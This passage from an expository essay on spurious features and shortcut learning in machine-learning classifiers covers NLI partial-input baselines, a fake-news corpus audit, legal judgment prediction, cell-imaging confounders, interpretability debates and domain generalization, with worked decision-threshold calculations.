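Researchers often use this test on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone shouldn't be enough to answer. But *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that on SNLI, a popular dataset, a model given only the second sentence got 70.1% of the answers right, compared with 88.3% when given both.

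Their main concern was the opposite result, when the restricted model fails. They built a dataset in which each sentence contained a code word, and only the pair of code words revealed the label. A model given either sentence alone could do no better than guess, but a model given both could score perfectly without understanding the sentences. Something similar happens in the real data, where adding just the last noun of the first sentence to the restricted model's input raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the noun "camera", for example, the model correctly classed "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because people in the training examples smile at cameras.

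A restricted model's success does not show that the full model takes the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a simpler model had answered correctly, in most cases from one sentence, and rewrote the other sentence by hand so that the right answer changed. On the SNLI examples, the full model's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of change, so it was clearly using the rewritten sentence. For the sixth, from "neither" to "implies", accuracy was only 42%, which seems to contradict their statement that it was consistently above 70%. The model probably used both the context and the shortcut.

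### A corpus of fake news

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used collection of 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Scores are in F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of articles labeled fake that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier labels fake.

A classifier given only each article's subject label scored 1.000, because no label was used for both real and fake articles. Another, given the title and text, scored 0.9935. Verma then removed the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles. Verma also removed duplicates, which had caused 19.4% of the test articles to appear in the training set too. After both changes, the score from title and text fell by only 1.21 percentage points, to 0.9814.

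The remaining difference was one of style, spread across many words. Real articles used "said" and the names of weekdays, and fake ones used "video" and "featured image". Deleting the 1,000 most influential words still left a score of 0.926. A reviewer who removed suspicious features one by one would have made little progress, and each feature would have looked too minor to matter.

Testing on later articles did not expose the problem. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. The publishers had kept their house styles, so the confounder was as useful as before.

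Testing on different subjects lowered the best simple classifier's F1 from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Most of this drop occurred because only 12% of the new articles were fake, compared with 46% before. When Verma restored the original proportion, F1 was 0.9427. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, beat the simple classifier on held-out articles from the training subjects, with a score of 0.9995, but scored 0.26 on the new subjects. Testing only on the training subjects would not have revealed this failure.

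Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on short political statements from another collection, where their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57. These statements average 18 words and the articles average 415, so the change in format may account for part of the failure. Even so, the two tests that changed the subject or the source were far more informative than the one that changed the date.

### Employment tribunal judgments

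Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, predicted whether claims in the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed. A useful forecast can rely only on what people know before the hearing, but the team had to work from summaries of published judgments, where a phrase such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result.

Their model used 5,000 three-word phrases, and a language model flagged 200 of them as revealing the outcome. A law professor and a doctoral candidate then judged a sample of 30 without seeing the language model's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%.

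The researchers used three methods to measure how useful the flagged phrases were. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for claims that won, claims that lost and claims that had some other outcome.

| Phrases the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| All in training, but not the flagged 200 in testing | 60.85 |
| All except the flagged 200, after retraining | 61.62 |
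| Only the flagged 200 | 56.07 |

The flagged phrases predict well by themselves, but the full model performs almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that the model can learn genuine legal signals once these phrases are removed. The table does not establish that, because the retrained model may have used giveaways missing from the list. The fake-news classifiers also kept most of their score after Verma removed the obvious leaks, but the signals they still used were no more legitimate than the leaks.

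The list probably contains sound features too. One flagged phrase with a large weight was "unauthorised deduction from", which could describe a claim about unpaid wages. The claimant would know that before the hearing, so deleting the phrase would be a mistake. Agreement between the professor and the language model was 53%, so there could be many errors of both kinds. Finding out what the model can forecast would require testing it on documents written before the decision, which researchers can rarely get.

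### Cells from two laboratories

In experimental science, researchers can deal with some confounders before they train a model. In *It's easy to fool yourself*, Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease, from microscope images of skin cells. In a pilot study of six people's cells on 12 plates, they used a program that scores sharpness and found that cells near the centre of a plate were in better focus. They then took a stack of images at different depths instead of a single image, which greatly improved the focus.

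For the main study, the researchers chose patients and healthy people of similar age, race and sex, spread their cells across the plates, and repeated the experiment weeks later. A simple classifier could still identify an image's batch and plate. This matters less than it would in an ordinary collection of images, because a batch helps predict the diagnosis only if it contains unequal numbers of cells from patients and healthy people.

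The researchers could not choose which laboratory supplied each person's cells. They tested the network 12 times, each time on one patient and one healthy person it had not seen. It beat chance in 11 tests and failed in the only one where both people's cells came from the same laboratory. That is only one pair, and Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that those two people may have been unusual. But it was also the only test in which the network could not use differences between laboratories to tell the two people apart, so the 11 successes are weak evidence that it had learned to recognize the disease. Testing more pairs from the same laboratory would settle whether it had.

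A second project compared nerve cells with and without a mutation that causes amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). A model given only the number of cells in each image did about as well as models given the whole image. Heatmaps highlighted empty space when the network correctly identified cells without the mutation. The researchers call cell density a confounder. Differences in how the cells were grown or plated seem a more likely cause of the density difference than the disease itself. ALS kills nerve cells, so the disease should leave more empty space in the images with the mutation, not in those without it.

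### Deciding whether to test

Tests take time and can be wrong, so a reviewer has to decide whether one is worth running. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a feature gains 2 points of accuracy if it is valid and loses 10 if it is spurious, compared with removing it. If p is the probability that it is spurious, keeping it gains 2(1 − p) − 10p points on average, which is positive only if p is below one in six. In general, the threshold is R/(R + K), where R is the gain from keeping a valid feature and K is the loss from keeping a spurious one.

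The reviewer starts with a p of 30%. Keeping the feature would lose 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points on average, so without a test it should go. A test is available that catches 90% of spurious features and wrongly flags 20% of valid ones. Out of 1,000 such features, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| **Spurious** | 30 | 270 | 300 |
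| **Chance that the feature is spurious** | 30/590, about 5% | 270/410, about 66% | 30% |

The reviewer should keep the features that pass and remove those that fail. This gains 560 × 2 − 30 × 10 = 820 points, or about 0.8 per feature, while removing every feature gains nothing. The test is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than about 0.8 points per feature. A perfect test would gain 1.4 points per feature.

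A weaker test can be useless. If it had the same false-alarm rate but caught fewer than about 63% of spurious features, p would stay above one in six even after a feature passed, so the reviewer would remove the feature whatever the result.

As with agreement between models, a second test of the same quality helps only if the two tests' errors are independent. Then two passes would lower p to under 1%. A feature that failed one test and passed the other would have a p of about 19%, and should still be removed. But Verma's classifiers would have passed repeated later-date tests, because each test would have missed the same confounder. A reviewer with time for two tests should choose two that are vulnerable to different confounders.

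The 90% and the 20% are assumptions. A developer could estimate such rates by planting features whose status is known, as *HullProbe* and Sharma did, but a planted shortcut may be easier to catch than one that nobody designed.

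## Whether an unexplained feature may stay in use

A feature can pass several tests without anyone learning why it predicts. The reviewer then has to decide whether the model may go on using it. The case for removal has three premises:

1. Nobody can check a feature that nobody understands.
2. An unchecked feature may fail without warning.
3. In high-stakes decisions, such as diagnosis or bail, that risk is unacceptable.

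The case is much stronger if removal also costs little, since there is then almost nothing to weigh against the risk.

### The case for removal

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against using black boxes, which are models too complicated for people to understand or kept secret by their owners. Developers often fit a second model to explain a black box. Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. The second model may also reach the same predictions from different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether people will reoffend, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race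 at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

One of Rudin's examples of failure without warning is from the 2018 California wildfires. Google displayed air quality predictions from a private company's model, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why because the model was secret, so the case is weaker evidence about features that a developer is free to test.

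Rudin also argues that removal often costs little. Limited data usually leave many models with nearly the best accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The program that found the list minimises

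(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

If an equally accurate interpretable model exists, the harm from a wrong removal, R, is close to zero. The threshold R/(R + K) is then also close to zero, so the reviewer should remove the feature even if it is almost certainly sound. This is a good argument, and a developer can test its main assumption by building the interpretable model. Rudin similarly proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

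Rudin's best evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. The lung texture is a harder case. Suppose it adds 3 points of accuracy that no other input can supply, and the developer accepts any model within 1 point of the best. Then every acceptable model uses the texture, even if there are many such models. Rudin suggests that an interpretable model might find the same patterns as a black box, and cites image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. Such a model could show a radiologist two matching patches of lung, but the radiologist might still not see what they have in common. The accuracy lost by removing a feature is not always small either, since Mouton and colleagues' robust networks did worse on normal medical images.

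### The case for retention

Medicine often uses treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Requiring a plausible mechanism would have ruled out lithium. It would also have allowed radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false.

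Durán and Jongsma (2021) give this position a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result because the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. This answers the premise that people cannot check what they do not understand. The tests for confounders support their argument, since none requires a name for the feature. But they do not conclude that a justified belief is enough for the doctor to act on. A doctor who reasonably believes that a patient has pneumonia still has to consider what happens if the belief is wrong.

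The comparison with drugs is weaker support for keeping an unexplained feature in use than it first appears. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random, so a confounder is unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups. High accuracy on held-out X-rays does not make a confounder unlikely. A closer equivalent would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to a model that uses the texture or one that doesn't, then compared the patients' health. Even then, the evidence for a feature may go out of date sooner than the evidence for a drug, because a hospital can replace its scanners much faster than human bodies change.

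Sullivan (2022) argues that the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity. For example, looking inside the Alzheimer's model revealed which feature it relied on, but not whether the disease caused that feature. However, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that a greater risk from error calls for more transparency as well as more external validation.

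High stakes alone are not a reason to remove a feature. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that in high-stakes decisions even one false negative could be too many, but if the texture is a sign of infection, removing it will also cause false negatives. If higher stakes make R and K both ten times as large, the threshold R/(R + K) stays the same. A good test becomes more valuable, though, because each mistake it prevents would do more harm.

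Some authors have called a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them. This is a fair practical point, since an accurate prediction doesn't help a patient if the doctor ignores it. But it would not apply at a hospital where doctors were willing to rely on a black-box model.

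### Do features with a known mechanism travel better?

If features with a known mechanism were less likely to fail, causes of the target should predict more reliably in new settings than other features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as different racial groups, and models were tested on domains not used in their training. All the features were readable entries in tables, so the study is relevant to features without a known causal role, not to features that people cannot perceive or name.

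Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because treatment for diabetes can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

Models that used all the features had the best accuracy, within the margins of error, in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on new domains.

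The causal models used very few features in some tasks, such as 5 out of 7,491 for predicting hospital deaths, and in seven tasks they did little more than give the most common answer. But the larger sets of arguably causal features didn't beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features per task, and found sets that did significantly better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those sets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is clearly a cause of the answer.

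The same cause can have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had done worst by comparison. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable links with the target, while the links of many non-causal features hardly changed. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some features or missed confounders, so the study did not test causal theory under the theory's own assumptions. Nastl and Hardt also say that their results do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions seldom hold in data like theirs. The critique makes little difference to a reviewer, who has to classify features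 with the same imperfect knowledge.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the causal model wins. A simplified version shows when that happens. Let the target be y = x + s·r + noise, where x is a cause, r is a non-causal feature, and all three have a variance of one and are independent. In training s = 1, so a model with both features learns x + r, and a causal model learns x. Their mean squared errors in deployment are:

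- **Both features:** (1 − s)² + 1
- **Cause only:** s² + 1

If nothing changes, the error is 1 with the non-causal feature and 2 without it. If the feature's link with the target reverses, so that s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = ½, so in this example the feature is worth keeping as long as the link retains more than half its strength. Removing it because the link might weaken slightly would make the model less accurate.

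A feature's correlation with the outcome can reverse, as asthma's does when a model sends patients home. Nastl and Hardt name predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a task where causal methods may help. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) created an extreme spurious correlation in clinical data and reversed it for the test. An ordinary model did worse than chance, and methods designed for new domains did better but still performed poorly.

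Existing benchmarks are a poor guide to how common such failures are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the leading benchmarks it audited probably lack the kind of change that would expose a harmful spurious feature. Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for groups of test examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of a benchmark's test set. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results do not show how often a typical user would meet one.

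An unexplained feature may indeed fail without warning, therefore, but features with a known mechanism can fail too. An explanation is still useful because it helps reviewers predict where a feature is likely to fail. A reviewer who recognises the metal token can predict that it will mislead the model at a hospital with different tokens. For the unexplained texture, the reviewer has to wait for data from that hospital to see whether the feature fails there.

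### Relearning what a feature means

A feature whose link with the label changes from place to place can still be useful if the model relearns the link in each place. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do this without any labels from the new place. They separate stable features, whose link with the label is the same everywhere, from unstable ones:

1. A model that uses only stable features gives each new example a provisional label.
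2. A second model learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
3. A formula corrects the second model for errors in the provisional labels.
4. The program combines the two models' predictions.

If the provisional labels are right with probability ε in both classes, and the second model gives a probability q, the corrected probability is

(q + ε − 1)/(2ε − 1)

One of their tests used coloured digits that the model had to classify as low (0–4) or high (5–9). The researchers deliberately mislabelled some digits so that shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time. In the theory, the program draws each provisional label at random, following the shape with 75% probability. The provisional label is right if the shape is right and the draw follows it, or if the shape is wrong and the draw goes against it, so ε = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Suppose that 90% of red digits in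 the new place are high. The program will label 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 60% of them high, and the formula gives (0.6 − 0.375)/0.25 = 0.9, the true proportion. If only 10% of red digits are high, the same calculation gives 0.1. The second model can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

A model trained in the ordinary way scored 27.9% on a test set where the link between colour and label was largely reversed. A model using only the stable features scored 70.6%, and the adapted model scored 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on correct labels from the new setting. Deleting colour instead of adapting to its new meaning would therefore have lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. The gains on real pictures were smaller. Adaptation raised accuracy on sketches from 69.7% to 71.8%, and all the methods performed about equally well on a set of medical images.

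The method has a mathematical guarantee only if the stable and unstable features are independent among examples with the same label. It did well on one artificial dataset that broke this condition, but the condition matters for the lung texture. If a new scanner sharpens both the texture and the white patches that the stable model uses, the provisional labels will agree with the texture more often than the true diagnoses do, and the program will give the texture too much weight. The developer also needs a stable feature to start from, so adaptation answers the premise about failure in new places only if someone has already checked the features used to produce the provisional labels.

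### Monitoring, restriction and withheld predictions

A hospital can keep the texture in use and compare the model's predictions with later diagnoses. Suppose the earlier figures, a gain of 2 points from a valid feature and a loss of 10 from a spurious one, apply to a year of use. If the hospital discovers after one month that the feature is spurious and the developer removes it at once, the loss falls to 10/12, or about 0.83 points. The threshold then rises from one in six without monitoring to 2/(2 + 0.83), or about 71%.

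Monitoring is rarely that fast for small failures. With 100 confirmed diagnoses and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 points, so a 10-point drop stands out. A 2-point drop would take about 2,500 diagnoses to detect as clearly, and a failure confined to a small group of patients could take years to find. For a model that predicts heart disease over five years, the outcomes arrive too late to help much. Some errors never enter the records, because patients whom the model wrongly clears may have no further tests. Monitoring therefore provides the missing warning, but only after the feature has caused errors for some patients. The premise about unacceptable risk still holds wherever a single error does irreversible harm.

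Under restricted use, the hospital lets the texture affect predictions only for the scanners, patients and decisions on which someone has tested it, much as a drug is licensed for particular conditions. This prevents failures from moving the model to an untested hospital, but not from changes that nobody records, such as a new routine for positioning patients, so restriction works best with monitoring. It also doesn't help if the feature harms a group within the tested population, as when a toxicity model suppresses comments by the people it is meant to protect.

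The strictest of these measures is to withhold a prediction when the unexplained feature alone decides it. The program makes each prediction with and without the texture. If the two answers differ, it gives neither and refers the patient to a doctor. Unlike conditional suppression, this measure leaves the feature active.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the texture changes the model's answer for 50 of every 1,000 patients, and that the model is right about 35 of those 50 with the texture and 15 without it. Referring the 50 patients to doctors is better than trusting the texture if the doctors are right about more than 35 of them, and better than removing the texture if they are right about more than 15. Referral addresses the premise about unacceptable risk, but only for the texture's own errors and only if the doctors do not simply defer to the model. Because nobody knows what the texture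 is, the doctors have to judge these patients on other evidence, and the hospital needs enough doctors to see them.
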